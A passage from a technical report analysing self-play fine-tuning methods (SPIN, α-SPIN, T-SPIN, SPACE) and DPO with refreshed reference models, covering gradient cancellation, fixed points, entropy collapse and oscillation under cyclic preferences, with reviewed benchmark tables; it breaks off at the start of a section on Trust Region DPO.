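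Chen and colleagues took the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was approaching its limit. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised β from 0.1 to 5 for the final round. At that β, a pair's weight falls below 0.05 once the gap between the two log-ratios reaches 0.6, so the final round could hardly have changed the model much. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the rounds continued with the same settings.

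### The first step of a round

When a round begins, every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The average DPO gradient is then

−(β/2) · [ average of ∇log π(y|x) over dataset answers − average of ∇log π(y′|x) over the model's own answers ]

The second average is zero. Written out as a sum over all possible answers, it is

Σ π(y′|x) · ∇log π(y′|x) = Σ ∇π(y′|x) = ∇ Σ π(y′|x) = ∇1 = 0

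The first equality holds because ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π. The sum of the probabilities is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

For example, suppose a model gives three outputs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Training draws one of them at random from this distribution and lowers its log-probability with a gradient step of size 1. In 70 per cent of draws, the most likely output is chosen and its logit falls by 0.3. In the other 30 per cent, its logit rises by 0.7. Its average change is −0.21 + 0.21, or zero, and the same holds for the other two outputs. Fresh samples therefore produce no squeezing effect on average.

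The remaining gradient is that of supervised fine-tuning on the dataset answers, multiplied by β/2, which is 0.05 when β is 0.1. This scaling matters little with an optimiser such as RMSProp, which Chen and colleagues used, because RMSProp divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size.

This makes SPIN's success puzzling, since further SFT made the same model worse. One possible explanation is that the model had already trained on these dataset answers, so the SFT gradient and SPIN's average first step were both small. Most of SPIN's gain would then have come from later steps, when the pushes on rejected answers no longer cancel. However, the SFT run also used four times as many dialogues, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rejected answers.

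### What breaks the cancellation

The average is zero only over many samples. A batch in the original experiments had 64 pairs, each with a different prompt, so the pushes on the rejected answers cancelled only roughly. If the model wrote new answers for every step, these errors would tend to average out. SPIN instead trains on the same stored answers for two epochs, so the errors recur.

The cancellation also requires the policy to be the model that wrote the samples. After the first update, the policy has changed but the stored samples have not. Suppose the old model gave three outputs probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the policy has moved to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. If all pairs have equal weight, pushing down the old model's samples changes each logit in proportion to the policy's probability minus the old model's, or −0.10, +0.05 and +0.05 here. The policy therefore keeps moving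 in the same direction. This increases KL(πₜ ‖ π), which has no upper limit, and only the shrinking weight on the pairs slows the movement.

That weight does not depend on how unlikely a rejected answer has become. Suppose an answer is now about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely than when the model wrote it, while the chosen answer's probability is unchanged. With β at 0.1, the margin is 1 and the weight is still 0.27, more than half its initial value. The current model would almost never write this answer, so training on fresh samples would have stopped pushing it down. Training on the stored copy keeps pushing it down, which creates the conditions for the squeezing effect.

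Chen and colleagues compared longer training on the same samples with training on new ones, and their results fit this analysis. Extra epochs on the first round's answers brought only small gains after the second epoch, and the model never reached the second round's score. The second round also had twice as many pairs, which may account for part of the difference.

### Samples from two past models

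Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, point out that the official SPIN code departs from the published algorithm by reusing samples from the previous round. From the second round on, half of the rejected answers come from the latest model and half from the one before it, but only the latest model is the reference. Chen and colleagues mention the reused samples when they describe their experiments, but their theorems cover only samples from the latest model.

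With this mixture, the first step of a round is no longer pure supervised fine-tuning. By the same calculation as before, lowering the probability of the older model's samples moves the policy further in the direction of the previous round's change, much like momentum in an optimiser.

The mixture also alters the point at which training stops. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove a general formula for the DPO optimum when chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions:

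optimal policy ∝ reference · (chosen/rejected)^(1/β)

Suppose that in the two-answer example the latest model gives the first answer 80 per cent of the time, matching the dataset, while the previous model gave it 50 per cent of the time. The first answer then makes up 65 per cent of the mixture of rejected answers. With β at 1, the optimum for the next round is about 90 per cent, so training would move a model that already matched the data away from it. Training can settle at the data distribution only once both past models match it.

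Despite this, mixing the samples helped in practice. Alami and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraChat200k for three rounds, with rejected answers from either one or two past models. These are the average scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard:

| Source of rejected answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model only | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |
| Two latest models | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |

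The average barely changed after the first round when samples came only from the latest model, as in the published algorithm. The evidence comes from one small model, and the differences are modest. The two set-ups should be the same in the first round, when there is only one model to sample from, but their GSM8K scores already differed by 1.1 points. By the third round the difference was 3.1 points.

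These runs used the method that Alami and colleagues propose, α-SPIN, which also changes the reference to a geometric mixture of the latest model and the original one:

ref ∝ πₜ^α · base^(1−α)

α-SPIN's change to SPIN is equivalent to adding a KL penalty that ties the policy to the original model. The experiments used α = 0.95, because below 0.8 the policy stayed so close to the original that its scores hardly improved. On MT-Bench, α-SPIN appeared to do better than SPIN in the humanities and science categories. Drawing rejected answers from all past models also gave promising results.

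Alami and colleagues call the official code inconsistent because its sampler and reference differ. They tried to make the two match in α-SPIN, but sampling from a geometric mixture of language models is difficult, so they trained another model to approximate the mixture. Performance declined from the second round on, which they attribute to the approximation, so the experiment does not show whether matching the sampler to the reference would help.

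### When samples approach the dataset answers

Two later papers with the same first author, Yibo Wang, ran SPIN for five rounds and found that its average score peaked in the third. Both attribute this to the difference between chosen and rejected answers disappearing as the model improves and its answers come to resemble the dataset's. If the two answers are identical, their log-ratios are equal under every policy, so the margin and gradient are zero and the loss stays at 0.693. The papers conclude that any policy is optimal at that point, which makes training unstable.

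This conclusion holds if the two answers in every pair are identical, but not if they only come from the same distribution. Two independent answers to an open-ended prompt are rarely the same, and the fixed-point theorem shows that the average loss then rises if the policy moves in any direction that changes the margins. A batch of identical pairs has zero gradient, so it can neither improve nor damage the model.

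A more plausible explanation is that the data are finite. As the two distributions converge, the average gradient shrinks, but the random differences between individual answers remain. Training can then lower the loss by memorising which of the 50,000 stored answers came from the dataset. The late rounds would then fit noise, and the model could get worse even though the true average loss has its minimum in the right place. Neither paper tests this directly.

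Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, propose a remedy called T-SPIN, which adds a third answer, y₀, written by the original model before any self-play. The loss is

ℓ( α · log[π(y|x)/π(y′|x)] ) + w · ℓ( α · log[π(y′|x)/π(y₀|x)] )

The first term compares the dataset answer with the latest model's answer, and the second compares the latest model's answer with the original model's. If y and y′ become identical, the second term still gives a gradient. The loss has no reference model because Wang and colleagues replace SPIN's KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They set α to 1, and they set the weight w (β in the paper) to 0 in the first round and 0.1 afterwards.

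They started with the same model as Chen and colleagues, trained it on 50,000 UltraChat answers, and averaged its scores on ten tests. The table includes a version of T-SPIN without the second term.

| Method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN without the second term | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
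| T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

SPIN's average fell by only half a point after its peak, but the change was uneven across benchmarks. MMLU dropped from 57.74 to 53.59, while IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 14.46 to 22.88. Almost 90% of T-SPIN's overall gain came from IFEval and GSM8K. The starting IFEval score was only 2.76, strangely low for a model already fine-tuned on dialogues, so part of the gain may reflect a change in answer format.

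The version without the second term is evidence against the paper's diagnosis. Like SPIN, it compares only the dataset answer with the latest sample, so its signal should fade too, yet its average did not fall in the late rounds. Removing the reference seems to have prevented the late decline, and the third answer added another 1.7 points. When Wang and colleagues kept all three answers but restored the reference, the resulting version did worse than T-SPIN in every round.

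They argue that the reference model causes trouble because it makes the training reward differ from the likelihood that governs generation. In SPIN's second round, nearly half of the samples had a higher reward but a lower likelihood, the mismatch described in the previous section. But a model that matched the data perfectly would assign the same average log-likelihood to dataset answers and its own samples, so a model that makes the dataset answers more likely has not matched the data either.

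Dropping the reference also loses SPIN's fixed point. The first term alone is minimized when the policy is proportional to (data/πₜ)^(1/α). With α at 1, a model at 50 per cent in the two-answer example would move to the dataset's 80 per cent in one round and back to 50 in the next. T-SPIN's steady scores therefore also depend on training not reaching the optimum, on the second term, or on both.

### Telling data from noise

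Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, keep the reference and abandon the pairwise comparison instead. Their method borrows from noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical technique for learning a distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. If half of the examples come from the data and half from the noise, the best possible classifier gives an example this probability of being real:

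data / (data + noise)

If the classifier computes this probability as π/(π + noise), where π is a model and the noise distribution is known, training the classifier also trains the model. The classification loss is lowest when π equals the data distribution. In SPACE, the previous round's model πₜ provides the noise. With equal numbers of dataset answers and samples, the loss is

−log σ(u) − log σ(−u′)

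where u is the log-ratio log[π(y|x)/πₜ(y|x)] for a dataset answer and u′ is the log-ratio for a sample. The loss depends on each log-ratio separately, not just on the difference between them.

Suppose the rejected response in the first section's worked pair is the model's own sample, so the log-ratios are −5 for the dataset answer and −18 for the sample. The DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.241, but the SPACE loss has risen from 1.386 to 5.007 because the dataset answer has become less likely. SPACE's weight on raising the dataset answer is now 0.993, while its weight on lowering the sample is almost zero. SPACE therefore stops lowering the probability of samples that have already become unlikely, whereas SPIN keeps doing so.

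Wang and colleagues prove that the data distribution minimizes this loss and that a model that reaches it stays there. They present this as an advantage over SPIN, but with the logistic loss SPIN has the same stopping point, and with β = 1 one round of exact minimization also reaches it. Wang and colleagues write SPIN's loss as a difference between two values of ℓ, whereas the original applies ℓ once to the difference between the log-ratios. Their version becomes constant when the data and samples have the same distribution, so any policy would be optimal under it. SPACE's real advantage is more likely to lie in finite data, where a pairwise loss does not determine the absolute probability of either response.

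The experiments used Mistral-7B, 50,000 UltraChat answers and ten tests, a slightly different set from the triplet paper's. The table gives average scores, including those for self-play versions of IPO and SimPO.

| Method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Self-play IPO | 48.42 | 48.54 | 48.13 | 48.24 | 48.45 | 48.42 |
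| Self-play SimPO | 48.42 | 49.11 | 49.33 | 48.83 | 48.52 | 49.36 |
| SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

SimPO's recovery in the last round depends on one test, MMLU-Pro, where its score jumped from 30.01 to 39.40, and the 39.40 looks like a misprint for 29.40. SPIN's scores do not decline smoothly. On GSM8K they went from 38.29 to 32.85, 40.26, 34.87 and 34.70. A gradually fading signal does not explain why SPIN's ten-test average fell in the second round and recovered in the third, as it also did in the triplet experiments. Overshooting or sampling noise could explain it.

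*SPACE* also measured the two rewards during the first round. Under SPIN, the reward for dataset answers fell, and the margin grew only because the reward for samples fell faster. This is likelihood displacement, and it occurred before the samples could converge on the dataset answers. Under SPACE, the reward for dataset answers rose. These measurements support a loss that controls each reward's level separately more than the theory of a vanishing signal.

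The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the new loss, because SPACE in effect fixes β at 1, ten times the value Chen and colleagues used in most rounds. Running SPIN with β at 1 would be a useful control.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of samples per dataset answer. Using three samples instead of one raised the first-round average from 50.18 to 51.25, but both settings scored 51.83 by the third round. Extra samples reduce noise in the part of the update that lowers the probability of rejected text, which may explain the early gain. Seven samples did no better than three and took over 18 hours per round, compared with about four hours for one.

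SPACE's first step is also supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When π equals πₜ, both weights are one half and the average gradient over the samples is zero, which leaves half of the SFT gradient. Redrawing the noise from the current model after every step would therefore reduce the whole procedure to SFT. Any benefit beyond SFT must come from holding the noise fixed while the policy changes, or from the randomness of finite samples.

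### The case for on-policy pairs

Pan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for DPO. They keep the chosen answers fixed, draw the rejected ones from the current policy throughout training, and leave the reference unchanged. For small β, they prove that the gradient is approximately that of

(β/2) · [ SFT loss on the chosen answers + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ ref) ]

The proof approximates the sigmoid weight with a straight line near zero, so the margin must be small, not just β. At a margin of 3, the true weight is 0.05, while the straight line gives −0.25. The result therefore describes early training better than later training.

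Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. For each prompt, a reward model ranked five answers from various sources, and the top-ranked one became the chosen answer.

| Chosen answers and method | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Open Assistant 2, SFT | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
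| Open Assistant 2, online DPO | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |
| UltraFeedback, SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| UltraFeedback, online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |

The two methods gave nearly the same results, although online DPO was slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons. Unlike in the SPIN experiments, SFT brought large gains on some tests. The chosen answers were new to the model and better than most of the alternatives, so the model had more to learn by imitating them.

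If DPO works mainly by imitation, the quality of the rejected answers should matter little. Pan and colleagues found that it did matter little, even for ordinary stored pairs. On UltraFeedback, they kept the worst answers as the rejected side and replaced low-quality chosen answers with the best ones, which raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When they kept the best answers as the chosen side and varied the rejected ones, the score only moved between 33.6 and 36.5.

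The argument that DPO reduces to SFT does not apply to the Olmo 3 recipe, where imitating the chosen responses did harm but contrasting them with much poorer ones helped. The rejected responses came from another, weaker model, and the policy's average gradient over such text is not zero.

Adding some on-policy text can still improve training on stored pairs. When Pan and colleagues made 10 per cent of the data on-policy, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with high-quality chosen answers, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with low-quality ones. Raising the share to 20 per cent brought no further gain, and with the high-quality answers the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points.

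The argument for on-policy data is stronger when both responses come from the policy and a judge picks the better one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins more of its comparisons than the current policy predicts, and that the change is larger for responses that appear more often in the data. At the start of a round, the policy predicts that every response wins half the time, so on-policy pairs raise the responses that win more than half and lower the rest. This resembles a reinforcement learning step with the win rate as the reward, and it can favour answers better than those in any existing dataset. SPIN has no judge, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its fixed dataset caps its performance.

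Kim and colleagues conclude that developers should update both the sampling distribution and the reference over several rounds, so that good responses appear more often in the comparisons. Their theorem treats each response separately, an assumption that did not always hold in their own experiments. One training step on a single pair made the chosen response and a response with a similar meaning more likely, but one step on a whole dataset made many chosen responses less likely. They attribute the decrease partly to similarities in meaning between responses, which on-policy sampling does not remove.

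## What repeated reference updates do to the objective

Kim and colleagues propose updating both the data and the reference model between rounds. A reference refresh replaces the reference with the current policy. The responses and labels stay the same, but the training signal changes because every margin returns to zero, pairs the model had nearly finished learning regain their full weight, and the tie to the original model loosens.

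### Damage becomes the baseline

The broken policy in the three-response example writes gibberish 99 per cent of the time. If its developers make it the new reference, the loss and the KL divergence from the reference change as follows:

| Policy | Loss before refresh | Loss after refresh | KL before | KL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.693 | 1.255 | 0 | 8.33 |
| Sensible policy | 0.491 | 0.951 | 0.62 | 4.54 |
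| Broken policy | 0.336 | 0.693 | 4.51 | 0 |

A refresh shifts all three policies' margins on this pair by the same amount, so the DPO loss ranks the policies in the same order as before. The gibberish still appears in no term of the loss, so the loss does not penalize it. If each response had its own logit, another round of training would still raise the chosen response's probability, to about 50 per cent by the time the loss returned to 0.336. But such a model would not have drifted into gibberish in the first place. A real network still has the shared parameters that caused the drift.

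Before the refresh, the divergence in the KL columns measured how far the policy had strayed from the reference. The refresh makes the broken policy the new reference, so its divergence drops to zero. The columns no longer record the earlier drift, and a return to sensible answers now increases the divergence.

Several of the repairs described earlier depend on that record. Asadi and colleagues' rule keeps the total probability of the chosen and rejected responses at its reference level. That level was 0.99 and is now 0.01, so the rule would hold the probability of the gibberish at 0.99. DPO-Positive penalises the chosen response only when its probability falls below its reference level, which is now also 0.01.

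The same thing happens less visibly in the worked pair from the first section, where the chosen response's log-probability fell from −40 to −45. Refreshing the reference resets its implicit reward from −0.5 to zero. If the next round lowers the log-probability by the same amount, it reaches −50, and the response is about 22,000 times less likely than at the start. The training logs would still show an implicit reward of −0.5 in each round. To see the total fall, developers need to keep the original model and measure against it, as *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* does in its evaluation.

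### Finished pairs regain their weight

With β at 0.1, a pair whose gap has grown by 50 nats has a margin of 5 and a weight of about 0.007. Refreshing the reference raises that weight to 0.5, about 75 times as much.

Whether a refresh helps depends on where the policy's margin between the two responses was before it moved 50 nats. If the reference favoured the rejected response by 50 nats, the policy now gives the two responses equal probability, but DPO has almost stopped training on the pair. This is the premature satisfaction that Yuan and colleagues describe, and a refresh lets training continue. If the reference gave the responses equal probability, the policy already favours the chosen one by a factor of e⁵⁰, and further training on the pair is of little use. A refresh gives the pair the same weight in both cases.

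Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, argue for refreshing the reference because weights fade. They train models that answer questions about images on easy, medium and hard pairs in turn, and reset the reference after each stage. They worry that the margin against a fixed reference can become very large on hard pairs, whose chosen responses are often ones the original model would almost never write. But a pair's weight depends on how far the policy has moved on it from the reference, regardless of how unlikely the response was at first. If earlier stages haven't changed the policy on a hard pair, its weight is near 0.5 under the old reference too. The refresh therefore matters most for pairs whose margins earlier training has already changed, directly or through shared parameters.

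The fading weight is also DPO's main brake on pairs with a single label, since their best margin is infinite. In the extreme case, developers would copy the policy into the reference after every step. Every margin would then be zero at every step, and the gradient for a pair would always be

−(β/2) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

Updating the reference model at every step turns the DPO loss, up to a constant, into the unweighted loss that made a model degenerate in tests by Rafailov and colleagues. Less frequent updates produce an objective between that loss and ordinary DPO.

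The danger is greater with stored pairs. Updating the reference restores the full downward push on a rejected response, even if earlier rounds already made that response extremely unlikely. Pushing down such an unlikely response is the condition for the squeezing effect. Fresh samples from the current policy are rarely so unlikely.

### The tie to the first model loosens

The formula for the best policy in the first section multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(r/β). If the result becomes the next reference and the reward stays the same, the second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After n exact rounds,

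policy ∝ first model · exp(n · r/β)

One round with β divided by n has the same optimum. Five rounds at 0.1 therefore end where a single round at 0.02 would.

If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, each round with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by e.

| Rounds | Equivalent β in one round | Better answer | KL from the first model | KL from the latest reference |
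|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 73.1% | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 88.1% | 0.328 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.653 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.693 | 0.00003 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 means that only 52.5 per cent of raters prefer the better answer, yet after five rounds the policy almost never gives the other one. The KL term barely reflects this change because it measures only the latest update. In the fifth round it is 0.005, while the policy's KL divergence from the first model is 0.653.

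Li and colleagues derive a more general version for rounds with different rewards, in which the rewards add up:

policy ∝ first model · exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/β)

They present this as an advantage because it splits one hard problem into several easier ones. That is reasonable if each stage teaches something new. But anything rewarded in all n stages counts n times, including a flaw in the data such as a preference for long answers. With their three stages and β = 0.1, a flaw shared by all the stages would be reinforced as strongly as in one stage with β ≈ 0.033.

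Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, reach the same recursion from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They identify it as KL policy mirror descent, an optimisation method whose KL term limits the size of each step. With repeated refreshes, β controls how fast the policy moves but no longer where it stops. If the reward is accurate, this may be what a developer wants, because the policy converges to the one with the highest reward. But the original reason for tying the policy to a fixed reference was that reward models are accurate only near the text they were trained on, and refreshing the reference does not widen that region.

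The equivalence holds when each round is solved exactly. Shu and colleagues show that solving a round inexactly adds an error to its mirror-descent step. In practice, DPO rounds usually stop well before their optimum. Five short rounds may well move a policy less than one long round, so the number of refreshes alone is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved.

### When the sampler moves too

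So far the reward has stayed fixed. In practice, the current policy often also generates the next round's responses, so each round changes the comparisons that train the next one. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* models this loop for a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. A table P gives the probability that raters prefer one response to another, for every pair, and these preferences need not fit the Bradley–Terry model.

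In round t, the reference and the source of the responses are both mixtures:

reference ∝ πₜ^α · original^(1−α)

sampler = λ · πₜ + (1 − λ) · fixed source

The reference never changes when α = 0 and is fully refreshed at the start of every round when α = 1. All responses come from a fixed source when λ = 0 and from the current policy when λ = 1.

The main analysis uses IPO, because its optimum has an exact formula:

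πₜ₊₁ ∝ reference · exp(w/β)

Here w is a response's win rate, the probability that it beats a response drawn from the sampler. The paper multiplies the win rate by β instead of dividing by it, so its β is the reciprocal of the one used here, and a value of 10 in the paper is 0.1 in this report. The formulas below use this report's β.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Raters as a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for instance when different people care about different qualities. No ranking fits such preferences. If each response wins its favourable comparison with probability ½ + a, and the original model and the fixed source both give all three equal probability, then every response wins half the time. An exact round therefore leaves the even split unchanged.

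The paper proves that this resting point is unstable if

α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1

Any small imbalance then grows into lasting oscillation. When the policy mostly writes A, C looks good because C beats A. Once the policy mostly writes C, B looks good, and then A does again.

This can happen without any refresh. Let raters prefer the winner 75 per cent of the time, so a is 0.25, with a fixed reference, fully on-policy data and β at 0.1. The left-hand side is then 0.0625/0.03, or 2.08. Applying the update to a slightly uneven start gives:

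| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

Although nobody's preferences changed during these rounds, a developer would ship a model that favours C if they stopped after round 5, but B if they stopped after round 6.

If only half the data came from the current policy, the left-hand side would fall to 0.52, and a policy that starts near the even split would settle. A reference that follows the policy makes oscillation easier to cause. At α = 0.9, the first term alone is 0.81, so a much weaker push is enough.

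The paper also gives a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting point, for any table of preferences:

α + (λ/(2β)) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1

The norm ‖P − ½‖ (the spectral norm) measures how far the preferences depart from even splits. It is 0.433 in this example. With fully on-policy data, the two conditions give these limits on β:

| α | Unstable if β is below | Sure to converge if β is above |
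|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed reference) | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 2.17 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 21.7 |
| 1 (full refresh) | always unstable | never |

Halving λ halves every limit in the table. With a full refresh, no β is large enough if any of the data is on-policy, because nothing pulls the policy back towards the original model.

The gap between the two columns widens as α grows, which shows how conservative the convergence condition is. The β it requires also grows with the number of responses. For K responses the paper bounds the norm by (K − 1)/2, so with a thousand responses, a fixed reference and fully on-policy data, the worst-case guarantee needs a β of about 250. A tighter version applies when each response is evenly matched with all but a few others, but nobody can check this for the vast number of responses a language model can give. The conditions are therefore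 useful for seeing whether changing a setting helps or hurts convergence, but not for choosing values for a training run.

### Collapse onto the favourite

Preferences that do form a ranking lead to a different problem. The paper assumes strong transitivity, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this. The theorem also requires each response to do strictly better than the response ranked just below it against at least one opponent.

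With a full refresh, the log-odds between adjacent responses in the ranking grow in every round. The probability of the top response approaches 1 and the policy's entropy approaches zero, which is known as entropy collapse.

When the reference keeps some of the original model, the policy stays short of this extreme, though it can come very close. If it settles, the log-odds between two responses are

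original model's log-odds + d/(β · (1 − α))

where d is the difference between their win rates. For two answers, d is simply the preference probability minus one half, whoever writes the samples. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the better answer, d is 0.1. With β at 0.1 and an even start, that answer ends at 73 per cent when α is 0, at 88 per cent when α is 0.5 and at 99.3 per cent when α is 0.8. Keeping a fifth of the original model in the reference thus leads, in the long run, to the same place as five full refreshes.

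The formula also qualifies two claims in the paper. The first is that the influence of any fixed reference fades over the rounds. The influence of the policy's starting point does fade, but the original reference is used again in every round, and for α below 1 its log-odds remain in full. They may be small next to the second term, which is why a diverse original model offers so little protection.

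The other claim is that on-policy sampling strengthens the collapse. The paper's bound for α below 1 contains a factor of λ, but the update rule does not produce one. With a fixed source of responses and a full refresh, each win rate stays constant and the policy still collapses, as in the case of n rounds with one reward. On-policy data can speed up the separation of good answers for some preferences, but collapse does not require this effect. Two good answers both beat a terrible one nearly every time, so comparisons with terrible answers barely distinguish them, and a policy that has stopped writing terrible answers produces fewer such comparisons.

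Collapse is harmless when a question has one right answer, but if 60 per cent of people prefer one style of reply and 40 per cent prefer another, it removes the second style.

### Simulations with HelpSteer ratings

To test these predictions, the paper uses HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated 35,331 model responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The paper takes 7,497 sets of four responses to the same prompt and builds a table of preference probabilities for each set. For each pair of responses, it picks one of the five qualities at random and converts the difference in ratings into a probability, so a response rated one point higher has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Of the resulting tables, 118 are cyclic and 4,924 are strongly transitive, and the paper discards the remaining third.

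The simulations apply the exact IPO update to each table for 3,000 rounds, starting from equal probabilities. They use no language model, and each policy is a set of four numbers.

On the cyclic tables, oscillations grew stronger on average as either α or the ratio λ/β increased. The results varied widely between tables, and some that oscillated only weakly would presumably need larger values to oscillate strongly. On the transitive tables, raising α or λ/β drove the final entropy close to zero. When λ varied separately from β, however, more on-policy data left the final entropy slightly higher, which fits the update rule better than it fits the bound with the extra λ.

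The same patterns appeared when each preference was estimated from only five simulated votes, though the timing of the collapse and the size of the oscillations varied between runs.

These simulations confirm that the formulas hold beyond a few hand-picked tables, but they provide much less evidence about how common the problems are. The cycles arise because the paper compares different pairs on different criteria, for example one on verbosity and another on correctness. Even with this deliberate mixing, fewer than 2 per cent of the sets were cyclic. Raters who judged each answer as a whole could produce more cycles or fewer.

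### What carries over to DPO

DPO's optimum has no simple formula when preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. DPO finds the Bradley–Terry rewards that come closest to matching the preferences, and the sampler determines which comparisons count most. The paper proves that the optimum is the same for every full-coverage sampler only if the preferences fit the model exactly. In that case, each round with a refreshed reference adds the same reward, so n rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by n, whichever full-coverage sampler generates the responses.

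For the circular preferences, the even split is unstable under DPO if

α² + 16a²λ²/(3β²) ≥ 1

This is the IPO condition with β divided by four. The factor comes from the sigmoid, whose slope at zero is one quarter, so a small lead in preference probability corresponds to a reward difference four times as large. With a = 0.25, a fixed reference and fully on-policy data, DPO becomes unstable when β falls below 0.58, compared with 0.14 for IPO. At the common β of 0.1, DPO becomes unstable once on-policy data makes up about 17 per cent of the total.

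The convergence guarantee becomes even more conservative. It depends on the square of the smallest probability that the sampler can give any response. With four responses, half the data on-policy and the other half from a fixed uniform distribution, it requires β to be greater than 128 even when the reference is fixed. The required β is impractically large for a language model, which gives most possible responses a tiny probability.

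Entropy collapse carries over with fewer qualifications. A full refresh again moves all the probability to the top response, and a partial refresh makes the distribution more concentrated as 1/(β(1 − α)) grows.

In the DPO simulations, a small β appears to be the main cause of both the low entropy and the cycles. Raising α also lowered the final entropy, but by less, and it barely affected the strength of the cycles. One possible reason is that DPO becomes unstable at much larger values of β, so many of the simulated runs would oscillate even with a fixed reference. For DPO, these results give more reason to worry about a small β than about refreshing the reference, at least where preferences are cyclic.

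### Collapse onto good text and drift into bad text

These theorems assume that every round reaches its exact optimum and that raters compare every possible response, including nonsense. Under those assumptions, repeatedly updating the reference repairs the broken policy, so none of the theorems predicts gibberish.

Suppose the developers use the broken policy as the reference, draw all three responses equally often and apply the exact IPO update with β at 0.1. The chosen response always beats the other two and the gibberish always loses to them, so their win rates are 0.83 and 0.17, counting a response compared with itself as half a win. One round therefore multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the gibberish by about 790. The chosen response's probability rises from 1 per cent to 89 per cent after the first round and 99.98 per cent after the second. Updating the reference helps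 here, because the probability would stay at 89 per cent if the reference were fixed at the broken policy.

Unlike at the start of this section, the comparisons now include the gibberish. Refreshing the reference while keeping the old pairs does not add it. Drawing new responses from the policy does, but this helps only if some of them are good answers. The broken policy writes the chosen response once in a hundred attempts, so in 98 per cent of its pairs a judge could only choose between two pieces of gibberish. About 300 samples would be needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the chosen response even once.

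Shu and colleagues prove a related limit for policies that can produce only the stored samples. If the best policy assigns total probability S to those samples, any such policy falls short of the optimum by at least β · log(1/S). Training for more epochs cannot close this gap, because reweighting the stored responses cannot add missing ones. Real networks generalise to text outside their samples, so the limit does not apply to them exactly.

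Entropy falls in both outcomes, so it can't be used to distinguish them. In the three-response example, it drops from 0.74 for the original model to 0.11 for the sensible policy and 0.06 for the broken one. A developer who sees entropy fall over several refreshes has to read the samples, or compare the chosen responses' probabilities with those under the original model, to find out whether the policy has settled on a good answer or a bad one.

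## Experiments with updated reference models

Experiments with updating the reference model have had mixed results. Updating it has raised language models' scores on fixed preference data, but in other set-ups it has come with longer answers, exaggerated traits and ruined images. Few of these experiments change only the reference model, so other differences may explain much of the variation in results.

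### Trust Region DPO

The strongest case for updating the reference model comes from *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. Its method, Trust Region DPO, updates the reference during a single training run on fixed data. It either replaces the reference with the current policy every τ steps (a hard update) or mixes a share α of the policy into the reference at every step (a soft update).

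The argument for updating concerns the curvature of the loss. For a pair with margin m, the second derivative of the DPO loss is

σ(−m) · σ(m) · ∇m∇mᵀ − σ(−m) · ∇²m

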